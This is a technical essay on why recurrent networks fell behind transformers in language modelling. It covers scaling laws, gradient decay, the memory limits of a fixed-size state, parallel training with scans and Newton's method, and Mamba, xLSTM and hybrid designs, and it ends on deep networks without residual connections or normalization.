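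As an LSTM gets wider, the compute used by the recurrent layer grows with the square of the width, while the compute used to score the vocabulary grows only in proportion to it. At 10^22 FLOP, most of an LSTM's compute could therefore go to the recurrent layer, unlike in the experiments. It is unclear whether this would make the curve steeper or flatter. The 2020 advice on model size was wrong partly because embeddings make up so much of a small model, and the same problem could affect an extrapolation from these LSTMs.

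One layer was the better choice at the sizes tested, which agrees with Droppo and Elibol's rule for speech of adding a layer for every 256 units of width. But by that rule, an LSTM with 2,560 units should have ten layers. An LSTM with a budget of 10^22 FLOP would probably be deep and need residual connections or something similar to train well, so the one-layer curve describes networks that people probably wouldn't choose at that scale.

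Two other settings affect the comparison in opposite ways. Sequences of 128 tokens favor the LSTM, because Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls behind mainly on later tokens. The transformer's advantage could be much larger with the contexts of thousands of tokens that language models now use. The training method favors the transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues passed gradients back through only 32 steps of the LSTM, a common way to save memory. The LSTM could still carry information forward for longer than that, but it got no direct signal about how a token affected predictions more than 32 steps later. The transformer got this signal across all 128 tokens.

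Scaling exponents depend on the training data as well as the architecture. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text generated by progressively simpler language models, down to one that predicts each word from only the previous word. The exponents changed steadily as the text became simpler. The difference measured on short stretches of web text could therefore be larger or smaller on other data. In speech, the corresponding gain grows as C^0.15 instead of C^0.28, only about half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

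None of these objections gives a strong reason to think that the slopes are equal. The speech experiments used deeper LSTMs with residual connections and normalization, and they also gave the transformer the higher exponent. Kaplan and colleagues' results on later tokens point the same way in much larger language models. The evidence that transformers improve faster with compute is fairly good, but the gain at 10^22 FLOP could plausibly be a factor of tens or of thousands.

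Extending the fits to 10^19 FLOP, roughly the scale of the translation systems of 2017, suggests that the transformer's gain over the plain LSTM would be about 50-fold. But Chen and colleagues' recurrent translator, which kept attention between the two languages, needed no more compute than the transformer to translate single sentences equally well. So the scaling runs are evidence against relying on a fixed-size state alone, but they don't rule out recurrent networks that also use attention, or show how much attention such networks would need to keep up with the transformer.

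## Why more compute did not give recurrent networks long context

An LSTM could do badly on later tokens for three reasons. Its fixed-size state may be too small to hold the earlier text. The state may be large enough but the network never learns to use it, because gradients fade over many steps and developers often cut them off. Or the network may be able to learn, but its training steps must run one after another, which leaves most of a modern chip idle. More compute would help to a different degree in each case.

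### How much context LSTMs used

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) measured how much earlier text a trained LSTM uses. Giving a standard LSTM language model only the most recent 150 tokens at test time on Penn Treebank, or 250 on WikiText-2, raised its perplexity by only about 1% compared with giving it all the earlier text. The LSTM therefore used about 200 tokens of context on average.

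Most of that range gave the LSTM only rough information. When Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled all the words more than 50 tokens back, the loss didn't change, but when they replaced those words with random text, it rose. The LSTM was therefore using which words occurred far back, but not their order. It also couldn't copy them reliably. If the next word had appeared only in the distant text, replacing it there with another word made no difference. Copying from that far back required a cache, an external store that the model searches for earlier contexts similar to the current one, much as attention does.

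Khandelwal and colleagues also varied the network's size, its dropout rate and the number of steps over which they passed gradients back. These changes affected perplexity but not the pattern of context use. But they trained these networks on at most about two million tokens, so the result may not hold for much larger LSTMs. Kaplan and colleagues had about 23 billion tokens of web text, and their LSTMs' predictions still stopped improving early in the 1,024-token context. The transformers' loss kept falling through the context, roughly as a power law in position, and it fell faster in larger models, so larger transformers made better use of context.

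A long memory does not help in this way with every kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a similar power law for video frames but not for images, where the loss is highest for the first pixels and near the center.

If LSTMs made no use of distant text at any size, their loss would have a higher floor than that of models that did use it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law with the number of preceding tokens. The loss of a model that uses only the last 200 tokens can't fall below the uncertainty that remains after 200 tokens, no matter how much compute is used to train it. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the same floor for both architectures, and they could not have detected a difference of this kind with sequences of 128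 tokens.

### Gradients over many steps

To learn that an early token matters for a later prediction, a network needs to know how the state x_t at step t depends on the state x_k at an earlier step k. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write this dependence as a product of Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of each number in one state on each number in the next:

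∂x_t/∂x_k = J_t · J_(t−1) · … · J_(k+1)

In a plain recurrent network, each Jacobian J is the recurrent weight matrix W multiplied by the slopes of the activation function. If every J shrinks every vector to at most a fraction η of its length, their product shrinks it to at most η^(t−k) of its length. The slope of the sigmoid function is never above 1/4, so gradients in a sigmoid network must vanish unless W can stretch some vector at least fourfold. Gradients can explode only if some Jacobians stretch vectors.

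When the state is a single number, each J is a single factor. The table shows what remains of a gradient of 1 for three constant factors.

| Steps back | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 117 |
| 200 | 7 × 10^−10 | 0.13 | 1.9 × 10^8 |

Training on more examples does little to overcome the shrinkage in the first column. Suppose the gradient varies randomly between examples by about 1, the size the signal would have without shrinkage. Averaging over n examples reduces that noise by a factor of √n, so the number of examples needed to detect the signal grows with the inverse square of the signal's size. Detecting a link across 50 steps would take about 38,000 examples, and one across 200 steps about 2 × 10^18. The calculation is rough, since training also changes the factor, but it suggests that moving the factor slightly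 closer to 1 would help more than adding an enormous amount of compute.

The LSTM supplies a better factor. Its memory cell follows the rule

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

where g_t is new content, the input gate i_t sets how much of it to add, and the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell to keep. Along this direct path, the factor for each step is just f_t, with no weight matrix or activation slope. The 1997 version fixed it at 1, and later versions let the network learn it. The gates also depend on earlier outputs, which creates indirect paths. But Can and colleagues analyzed the full Jacobian, and *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites their finding that, in a suitable limit, the forget gate still plays a central part in setting how long an LSTM remembers.

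According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018), a network needs a forget gate near 1 − 1/T and an input gate near 1/T to remember for about T steps. In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (2018), Tallec and Ollivier proposed starting training with the gates in this range. Because a gate is a sigmoid, a bias of log(T − 1) sets the forget gate to 1 − 1/T. For 200 steps, the bias is about 5.3 and the forget gate is 0.995, so 37% of the gradient remains after 200 steps.

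A cell with constant gates at these values computes a running average of its inputs. The average gives neighboring words almost the same weight, so it keeps the topic of a passage but loses the order of the words. This may partly explain what Khandelwal and colleagues observed, although real gates change from token to token.

Recurrent networks can keep gradients from vanishing without the LSTM's gates, at least on a simple task. Pascanu and colleagues trained ungated networks on long sequences with one of two symbols near the start and either the same symbol or the other near the middle. At the end, the network had to report both symbols in order. Ordinary training failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, even with gradient clipping to prevent explosions. They then added a penalty for changes in the gradient's size as it passed back through the sequence. With both the penalty and clipping,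 every run succeeded at lengths of up to 200 steps, and the trained networks could handle sequences twice as long as those in training.

Developers also limit context when they pass gradients back through only a few dozen steps, as Gundlach and colleagues did with 32. More hardware can remove this limit. Passing gradients through a whole sequence requires storing every intermediate state, so memory use grows in proportion to the sequence's length, but the number of operations per token stays the same. The benefit may be small, though, since changing the cutoff did not alter how Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTMs used context.

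### What a fixed-size state can hold

Even with perfect training, the size of a recurrent network's state limits how long a random string it can reliably repeat. Suppose the state has 10 bits, so it can take 2^10, or 1,024, different values. The network reads a string of 12 random bits and must then repeat it. There are 4,096 such strings, but the network always writes the same output from a given state, so it can repeat at most 1,024 of them correctly, or 25%. Each extra bit in the string halves that maximum share.

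In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove a general limit on how well a recurrent network can copy a string. If the network's state can take S values and the string has L tokens from an alphabet of D, the success rate on random strings is at most S/D^L. This limit holds however many parameters the network has and however much compute it uses for each update. Extra compute helps only if it goes toward a larger state, so copying arbitrary text of any length requires, in principle, a memory that grows with the text.

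However, this limit lies far beyond the contexts where LSTMs first fell behind. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the memory cell in Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM, with 384 units, could hold almost 800 tokens, about six times the length of its training sequences. A real network can't use every bit of its state, but it also doesn't need to store text word for word to predict what comes next. Limited capacity therefore probably doesn't explain the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

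Jelassi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the problem is learning. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and even the longest contain only about 1,400 bits. Their LSTM had 40 million parameters, the most they could train successfully. It learned to copy shorter strings but never learned the full task. Transformers learned it from a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model, a 2023 recurrent design called Mamba.

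A transformer avoids the counting limit by storing vectors for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and writing the token that followed them. The number of parameters it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. The transformers they trained seemed to do something similar. Accuracy fell when the string contained repeated sequences of five or more letters, which make such a search ambiguous.

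The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba models and Pythia transformers an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size. Perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, so it can hide a large gap in a particular skill.

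The order of the information also matters. In a related lookup task, Jelassi and colleagues put the question before the text instead of after it. The fixed-state models then answered perfectly, even on texts longer than any in their training data, because they could look for the match and discard everything else.

### Recall in ordinary text

Ordinary text often requires recall, even though people rarely ask a language model to copy random letters. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a reader who sees "Tim" again can predict "Rice". *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) identified such cases by marking the second word of any pair that had already occurred in the context but was uncommon in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention and the alternatives.

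The table gives perplexity for two of their models, each with about 360 million parameters. RWKV's inventors call it a recurrent network, but Arora and colleagues analyze it as a convolution.

| Model | Repeated uncommon pairs | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 3.82 | 10.51 |

Outside the repeated pairs, RWKV was slightly better than the transformer. Scale did little to make up for weak recall. On the repeated pairs, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, while Hyena, a convolutional model with 1.4 billion, had 3.43. Arora and colleagues didn't test LSTMs, and these results don't transfer directly to them, because the convolutional models mostly use fixed filters, whereas an LSTM's gates depend on its input.

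Arora and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model reads a list of pairs and then answers several queries about them. A two-layer attention model using vectors of 64 numbers solved it at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. The convolutional models needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

### The price of a larger state

If a state is too small, developers can enlarge it. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the same kind of task. Within each type of model, a larger state almost always improved recall, although some types recalled more than others with a state of the same size. The paper also proved that any recurrent model needs a state proportional to the sequence's length to solve the task exactly. A recurrent network can therefore match attention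 on recall in principle, but only by giving up the fixed memory that makes it efficient to run.

One comparison used models with about 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Mamba, a recurrent model, generated about 26 tokens per millisecond, while the transformer generated only one because it had to keep reading from its growing store of earlier tokens. Their overall perplexities were close, at 7.26 for the transformer and 7.48 for Mamba, but on a test of extracting facts from documents the transformer scored 73% and Mamba scored 13%.

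Enlarging an LSTM's state also requires many more weights. The LSTM's three gates and its new content each depend on the whole previous output, so a network with h units has about 4h² recurrent weights. Storing 100,000 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 49,000 units with 32-bit numbers, and therefore about 9.5 billion recurrent weights. Storing a million tokens would take about 950 billion. More compute could have let LSTMs store more context, but each tenfold increase in context multiplies the weights, and the operations per token, by a hundred. In a transformer, the operations per token grow at most in proportion to context length, and the number of weights need not grow.

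### Steps that must wait for one another

The third obstacle is that a recurrent network must process the tokens of a sequence in order. This limits its speed, not what it can represent or learn. Kaplan and colleagues trained on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a transformer layer, the hardware can process all 524,288 tokens at once. In a recurrent layer, it can process only 512 at a time, one from each sequence, so it needs 1,024 consecutive steps. If the context were 100 times longer and the batch had the same number of tokens, the batch would hold only five sequences, and the hardware would process five tokens at a time for 102,400 steps.

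Larger batches would keep the hardware busier, but Kaplan and colleagues found that increasing the batch size brings diminishing returns beyond a critical size, which reached one to two million tokens by the end of training for their largest models. Long context was therefore hardest to train on the hardware that made large amounts of compute affordable.

A better algorithm can avoid calculating the states in order. It guesses all of them at once, treats the network's update rule as a system of equations, and improves the guesses together with Newton's method. *ParaRNN* (2025) reports that classical recurrent networks trained in parallel at large scale are competitive with modern architectures, with no loss of training efficiency. If that result holds up, training was slow because of the methods available at the time, not because of recurrence itself. But faster training doesn't stop gradients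 from vanishing, because they still pass through the same number of steps.

### Training without the chain

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (June 2026) removes the long chain of steps from both the calculation and the gradient. This helps show how much of the trouble came from backpropagation through time, the standard training method, which runs the network over a whole sequence and passes gradients back step by step.

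The new method, Supervised Memory Training, uses a transformer as a teacher. One part of the transformer compresses the text so far into a memory of fixed size. Another part predicts each later token from that memory and the tokens in between, so the memory has to contain whatever helps predict them. The recurrent network only has to learn the single step of predicting the teacher's next memory from the teacher's current memory and the next token. Training can process all these steps in parallel, and the gradient path between two distant tokens stays short.

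The network then has to run on its own memories, and small errors accumulate. To correct this, a second stage runs the network over whole sequences and trains it to stay close to the teacher's memories. This stage is sequential, but the paper treats it as light fine-tuning.

On five artificial tasks, including retrieval, copying and tracking a stack of items, networks trained this way did better than those trained with backpropagation through time in every setting tested. Backpropagation through time did poorly even on simple retrieval once sequences became long. The new method was also much better for predicting images pixel by pixel, where a line in one row may continue in the next row, hundreds of steps later. The recurrent architectures were the same in both cases, so backpropagation through time was an obstacle to long memory.

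The evidence is less clear for language. When models predicted simple children's stories one character at a time, both methods needed about the same amount of text to reach a given loss. The new method mainly reduced the number of sequential operations. The paper attributes this to most dependencies in language being short-range, which suggests that better gradients alone would not have made recurrent language models much better on short texts. All of these runs lasted at most a day on one graphics processor, so they provide little evidence about large models with long contexts.

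In one experiment, more compute did lead to longer memory. When the teacher was trained to predict only one step ahead, its objective did not directly reward remembering an early token that mattered much later. The networks still learned to remember it if the teacher and the recurrent network trained together. According to the paper, information about what to remember moves back one step with each parameter update, so learning a link across T steps takes at least T updates. That is a much milder obstacle than exponential decay.

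Compute can also partly replace memory. As the training budget grew, the teacher reached the same loss on the children's stories with a smaller memory, presumably because it learned better which details it could drop. These savings depend on the text being predictable, so they don't extend to random strings, in which no detail can be dropped.

The method works with single recurrent layers that use LSTM-style gates, but not yet with ordinary stacks of LSTM layers, whose memory is spread across the layers in a way that the teacher can't easily reproduce. It also needs a transformer, so researchers could not have used it before 2017. It improved associative recall compared with the older training method but did not solve it, and associative recall accounted for most of the gap between attention and the alternatives tested in Zoology.

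## Recurrent and attention-free models built since the transformer

Recurrent language models returned in the 2020s with designs such as Mamba and xLSTM. Like earlier recurrent models, they carry a fixed-size state forward, but they calculate it in a way that lets the hardware process a whole training sequence at once. In their developers' tests, they match or slightly beat transformers on average loss without using any attention. They do much worse on tasks that require looking up an exact detail, and many developers have put some attention layers back.

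Other researchers built models with neither attention nor recurrence. In 2021, MLP-Mixer classified images with two alternating feed-forward networks, one that mixed information between image patches and one that worked within each patch. gMLP, from the same year, applied a gated version of this idea to images and text. In both designs, the weights that combine positions stay fixed after training, whereas attention calculates new ones for every input. Adding a small amount of attention improved gMLP's results on language tasks that compare two sentences. Both designs kept residual connections and normalization.

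### Computing a recurrence in parallel

The newer recurrent models mostly use a linear update:

h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + b_t

Here h_t is the state after token t, a_t sets how much of the old state to keep, and b_t is the new content. Both a_t and b_t may depend on the current token, but not on the previous state. Substituting the rule for h_(t−1) gives

h_t = (a_t·a_(t−1))·h_(t−2) + (a_t·b_(t−1) + b_t)

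Two steps combined have the same form as one step, with new values for the two coefficients. For example, if one step multiplies the state by 0.5 and adds 3, and the next multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 1, together they multiply it by 0.4 and add 3.4. The hardware can combine all neighboring pairs of steps at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, needs about 12 rounds for a sequence of 4,096 tokens instead of 4,096 consecutive steps.

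In an LSTM, the gates and the new content depend on the network's previous output, which depends on the previous cell. So although the memory cell's update looks like the same rule, with the forget gate as a_t, its coefficients are unknown until the previous step has finished. Two steps also can't be combined into one step of the same form, because one sigmoid function ends up inside another.

In *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), Feng, Tung and colleagues removed this obstacle by calculating the gates and the new content from the current token alone. They also dropped the LSTM's output gate and the functions that limit the size of its values. On an older graphics processor, their minLSTM completed a training step 235 times faster than an LSTM with sequences of 512 tokens, and 1,361 times faster with 4,096. These factors exaggerate the practical gain, because the researchers wrote both networks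 in plain PyTorch instead of using the library's optimized built-in LSTM. The minLSTM also needed about 88% more memory.

The drawback of this simplification is that a minLSTM's gates can't respond to what the network has already stored. Adding layers makes up for much of this. The first layer's output depends on earlier tokens, so gates in the second layer can respond to those tokens indirectly. On a task that requires copying relevant tokens and ignoring the rest, accuracy rose from 38% with one layer to 86% with two and 96% with three.

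The evidence from language is thin. Feng and colleagues trained small models to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. The minLSTM reached a test loss of 1.555 after about 625 training steps, and a transformer reached 1.547 after 2,000. With so little text, overfitting affects the results more than anything that would limit a large model. Feng and colleagues expect the results to hold at larger scales because the minLSTM resembles recurrent models that already work at those scales.

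### Mamba and its successors

The best known of those models is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. It is a state space model, a type that adapts equations for continuously changing systems to sequences of tokens. An earlier state space model, S4, used the same coefficients for every token, so it could not keep some tokens and discard others. Mamba's coefficients depend on the current token, much as an LSTM's gates do. On the copying task, S4 was 18% accurate and Mamba almost 100%.

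Mamba-2, from 2024, shows how close this kind of recurrence comes to attention. Its state is a matrix, H_t, which it updates by

H_t = α_t·H_(t−1) + γ_t·B_t·x_t

where x_t is the input and α_t is a number between 0 and 1. B_t is another vector calculated from the current token, and B_t·x_t is the table of products between the entries of the two vectors. To read the memory, the layer multiplies the state by a third vector, C_t. Writing out all the steps gives the output as a sum over every token s up to t:

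y_t = Σ (α_t·…·α_(s+1))·γ_s·(C_t·B_s)·x_s

Each earlier input x_s contributes in proportion to the match between C_t and B_s. Attention does nearly the same thing, weighting each token's value, which carries its content, by the match between that token's key and the current token's query. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies C with the queries, B with the keys and x with the values. The main differences are that Mamba-2 gradually discounts older tokens and has no softmax. Without softmax, the layer can add all earlier tokens into one matrix instead of storing each separately.

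This design also avoids the large increase in recurrent weights that a bigger LSTM state requires. Mamba-2 has no recurrent weight matrix, because a single number, α_t, controls how fast the state fades. Doubling the length of B and C doubles the state and adds only the weights needed to calculate the longer vectors.

Lahoti and colleagues trained several architectures on the same 100 billion tokens, with a context of 2,048 tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 10.51, Mamba-2 had 10.47 and the new Mamba-3 had 10.35. A variant of Mamba-3 that does more arithmetic for each update of its state reached 10.24. Average scores on a set of standard benchmarks were 55.4% for the transformer, 56.4% for Mamba-3 and 57.6% for the variant. These differences are small, and the team includes both of Mamba's inventors, but the results suggest that attention brings little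 or no advantage in average loss at this scale and context length.

Linear updates lose some abilities, such as computing parity, which means telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A network can do this by flipping the sign of its state at every 1. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink the state but never flip its sign, and it did no better than guessing. Mamba-3 can also rotate pairs of numbers in its state, and it solved the task perfectly. The rotation amounts to a rotary encoding whose angles depend on the current token.

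Much of the interest in these models comes from how efficiently they run. Lahoti and colleagues measured the time to process a prompt and generate text. Mamba-3 took about as long as a one-billion-parameter Llama transformer with 512 tokens, but was about seven times faster with 16,384.

### The xLSTM scaling runs

A model that matches the transformer at 1.5 billion parameters could still fall behind with more compute, as the LSTM did in the scaling experiments. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested this most extensively in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They helped develop xLSTM, and they include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM.

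Despite its name, the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM lacks the LSTM's nonlinear recurrence. The original xLSTM had two kinds of cell, one of which kept the gates' dependence on the previous output. The 7-billion-parameter model uses only the other, parallel kind, which stores its memory in a matrix and reads it with a query vector. According to Feng and colleagues, an earlier xLSTM built only from these parallel cells did about as well as one with both kinds, and sometimes better.

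Beck and colleagues trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 Llama 2-style transformers. The models ranged from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and each run used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest run used several times the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, so these results need much less extrapolation than the LSTM fits of Gundlach and colleagues. At every level of compute, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

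They also fitted power laws to the loss, without subtracting an irreducible part. The table gives the exponents.

| Training tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The transformer has the slightly higher exponent in every column. With the exponents for 22 tokens per parameter, a thousandfold increase in compute would reduce xLSTM's efficiency relative to the transformer by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 7 for the plain LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' fits. xLSTM therefore scales almost as well as the transformer, though its lead might eventually disappear.

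Part of that lead comes from the compute that attention uses to compare tokens. Beck and colleagues counted these operations, which the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter and token leaves out. Most runs used a context of 8,192 tokens, at which, by a rough calculation, the comparisons take about 40% of the compute in a transformer layer 1,024 units wide and about 14% in one 4,096 units wide. xLSTM can use that compute for more parameters. When each architecture had the best size for its compute budget, models of the same size had about the same loss regardless of architecture. So xLSTM seems to win because its way of mixing tokens takes less compute. This saving matters less as models get wider, which may also explain the transformer's slightly higher exponent. It matters more with longer contexts, and xLSTM's advantage grew as Beck and colleagues increased the context from 2,048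 to 16,384 tokens.

The training recipe could have favored xLSTM, because Beck and colleagues derived it from the one for their own 7-billion-parameter model and used it for both architectures. This is a real concern, since ResNet-50 and the vision transformer each won with the recipe tuned for it. But the best transformer size grew with compute at almost exactly the rate that an independent group had found, which suggests that nothing was badly wrong with the transformer runs. A more serious limitation is that Beck and colleagues compared only loss. A model can have a low average loss and still recall poorly, as the Mamba models did with the phone books.

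### Training nonlinear recurrences in parallel

Linear updates are not the only way around step-by-step training. The use of Newton's method in *ParaRNN*, described earlier, keeps the gates' dependence on the previous state. In each round, the program approximates the nonlinear steps by linear ones near its current guess. The corrections δ_t to the guessed states then follow

δ_t = J_t·δ_(t−1) + r_t

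where J_t is the Jacobian of the step and r_t measures how far the guess is from satisfying the update rule. This equation has the same form as a linear recurrence, so a scan can solve it. Three rounds were enough for the networks in the paper, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step calculation.

An ordinary LSTM would still take too much compute to train this way. With a state of 4,096 numbers, the full Jacobian for each token has about 17 million entries, and the scan has to multiply these matrices together. *ParaRNN* describes a simplified LSTM in which each unit's gates use previous values only from that unit, and feed-forward layers mix the units afterwards. The simplified network can still solve the parity task, which Mamba-2 could not.

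At 7 billion parameters, this LSTM had a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 8.62 for Mamba-2 and 9.55 for a transformer. The transformer's result looks poor, because its loss was about 5% higher than Mamba-2's, whereas Lahoti and colleagues found almost no difference between the two architectures in smaller models. The training recipe or tuning may not have suited the transformer, so Mamba-2 is the safer model to compare the LSTM with.

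The LSTM's loss was about 3% higher than Mamba-2's. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, that gap is equivalent to a roughly 1.7-fold difference in compute. If the run used about 20 tokens per parameter, it took roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' fits imply that, near that scale, a plain LSTM would need thousands of times as much compute to match a transformer.

The two results are compatible because the networks differ greatly. Gundlach and colleagues used a single recurrent layer, while the network in *ParaRNN* has many layers, with feed-forward blocks between them and a short convolution that combines information from neighboring tokens. The results suggest that much of the plain LSTM's disadvantage in loss came from the rest of the network, and that a gated recurrence can do well in a better network.

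### Putting some attention back

In Lahoti and colleagues' experiments, removing attention mainly hurt recall. They tested the models with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. SWDE and FDA test whether a model can extract facts from web pages and documents, while SQuAD and TQA test question answering. The hybrids have one attention layer for every five recurrent ones. Higher scores are better.

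| Model | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 67.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 40.1 | 64.5 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 58.2 | 71.0 | 45.6 | 66.1 |
| Mamba-3 hybrid | 58.5 | 65.9 | 47.0 | 64.8 |

The models without attention scored less than half as high as the transformer on FDA, but only a few points lower on TQA. Mamba-3 had a better perplexity than Mamba-2 but was no better at extracting facts. The Mamba-3 variant that does more arithmetic per update raised the FDA score only to 29.3. These results fit the proofs that a fixed-size state limits recall however much compute goes into each update.

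Hybrids with attention in one layer out of six recovered the loss on the extraction tasks and even beat the transformer there. A model therefore seems to need some attention for accurate recall, but far less than a standard transformer has. Lahoti and colleagues, who include Mamba's inventors, predict that developers will use linear layers mostly in combination with attention.

Hybrids can be sensitive to small design choices. In one test, the model must find a fact hidden in a long text. At 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, Mamba-3 succeeded 88% of the time and the Mamba-3 hybrid only 36%. Adding a normalization layer raised the hybrid's score to 100% but lowered its score on the FDA benchmark from 65.9 to 52.4. The transformer failed completely at that length, possibly because of its rotary position encoding.

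Several companies have released large hybrids. Lahoti and colleagues cite models from the Kimi team, NVIDIA and Tencent, and write that such models match pure transformers and are much more efficient. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), a study of how hybrids retrieve information, also cites IBM's Granite 4.0, from October 2025, and Qwen3.5, from February 2026. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Falcon-H1, another hybrid family.

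*Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that the attention layers look up information in the earlier text, while the linear recurrent layers help build the query that determines what the attention layers look up. If so, the recurrent layers are more than an efficient replacement for the attention layers that developers removed.

Recurrence can also improve a model that keeps all of its attention. In a standard transformer, each layer uses only its own representations of earlier tokens, so the lower layers have no access to what the upper layers computed for the previous token. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) passes an upper layer's result for one token to the layers that process the next. Exact training would again have to go token by token, so the paper uses a parallel approximation that processes each sequence once and then recalculates it in two interleaved halves.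 This roughly doubles the compute per token, but models with 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters still reached a lower loss than ordinary transformers with equal training compute. Generating text took 9% longer.

### What the newer models borrowed

These models show that a language model can now reach a low average loss without attention, at least up to about 10^23 FLOP. They are weaker evidence that the field could have done without the transformer, because they reuse so much of it. The xLSTM design alternates a layer that mixes information between tokens with a feed-forward layer that processes each token separately, as the transformer does. Mamba-3 follows the layout of Llama, a family of transformers, including its SwiGLU feed-forward blocks and its normalization before each block. *ParaRNN* replaces a transformer's attention layers with an LSTM and some parts from Mamba.

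The comparisons therefore test only the operation that mixes tokens and hold much of the surrounding design constant. They can't show how well a linear recurrence would have worked in a network from 2016. Some of the parts it would have needed, such as residual connections, normalization and Adam, already existed. Others, such as SwiGLU and the scaling laws used to divide compute between parameters and data, came later. The same limitation applies to ConvNeXt, whose design is also modeled on a transformer.

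The parallel scan was available decades before Mamba. The version that Feng and colleagues cite dates from 1990, and Eric Martin and Chris Cundy used it to train linear recurrent networks in 2018. Feng and colleagues note that minGRU, the simpler companion to their minLSTM, is the same as Martin and Cundy's network except for one activation function. Yet linear recurrence did not become a serious rival to attention in language modelling until Mamba, five years after Martin and Cundy's work. One possible reason for the delay is that linear recurrence needed ideas from the transformer, such as reading a large memory with queries and keys. Another is that few people worked on recurrence once the transformer had succeeded.

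## Training deep networks without residual connections or normalization

ConvNeXt, MLP-Mixer and Mamba-3 don't use attention, but all three keep residual connections and normalization. These two may be harder to replace than attention, or they may use so little compute that few people had a reason to replace them. Several groups have tried to train deep networks without one or both of them.

### Why deeper networks trained worse

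In the ImageNet experiments of He and colleagues, a 34-layer network without residual connections had higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training. Training for three times as many steps did not solve the problem.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, plain networks became harder to train as they got deeper, and one with 110 layers had an error above 60%. The test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110. A residual network with 1,202 layers learned its training images almost perfectly, but its test error rose to 7.93%, probably because it overfitted.

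*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that, in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 without residual connections and by 1.51 with them. Part of the difference comes from the learning rate, because the 44-layer network without residual connections would train only at a tenth of the rate used for the others.

### What happens to a signal over many layers

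Before training, each layer multiplies its input by random weights, so the size of its output depends on how large those weights are. Small errors in their scale compound across layers. For example, if every layer reduces the signal's variance by a fifth, almost none of that variance is left after 50 layers.

A residual block calculates x + F(x), where F stands for the layers that the connection bypasses. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) explains that with standard initial weights, F(x) has about the same variance as x, so each block roughly doubles the variance. A residual connection therefore stops the signal from vanishing but makes it explode. Normalization inside F fixes this by giving F's output a variance of about 1 however large x is, so each block adds about 1 to the variance instead of doubling it.

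| Variance of a signal that starts at 1 | After 10 blocks | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layers that each multiply it by 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.000014 | 2 × 10^−10 |
| Plain layers that each multiply it by 1.2 | 6.2 | 9,100 | 8 × 10^7 |
| Residual blocks without normalization | 1,024 | 10^15 | 10^30 |
| Residual blocks with normalization | 11 | 51 | 101 |
| Residual blocks that each add 0.04 | 1.4 | 3 | 5 |

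Zhang and colleagues prove that when a network's outputs blow up in this way, some of its gradients must also be large.

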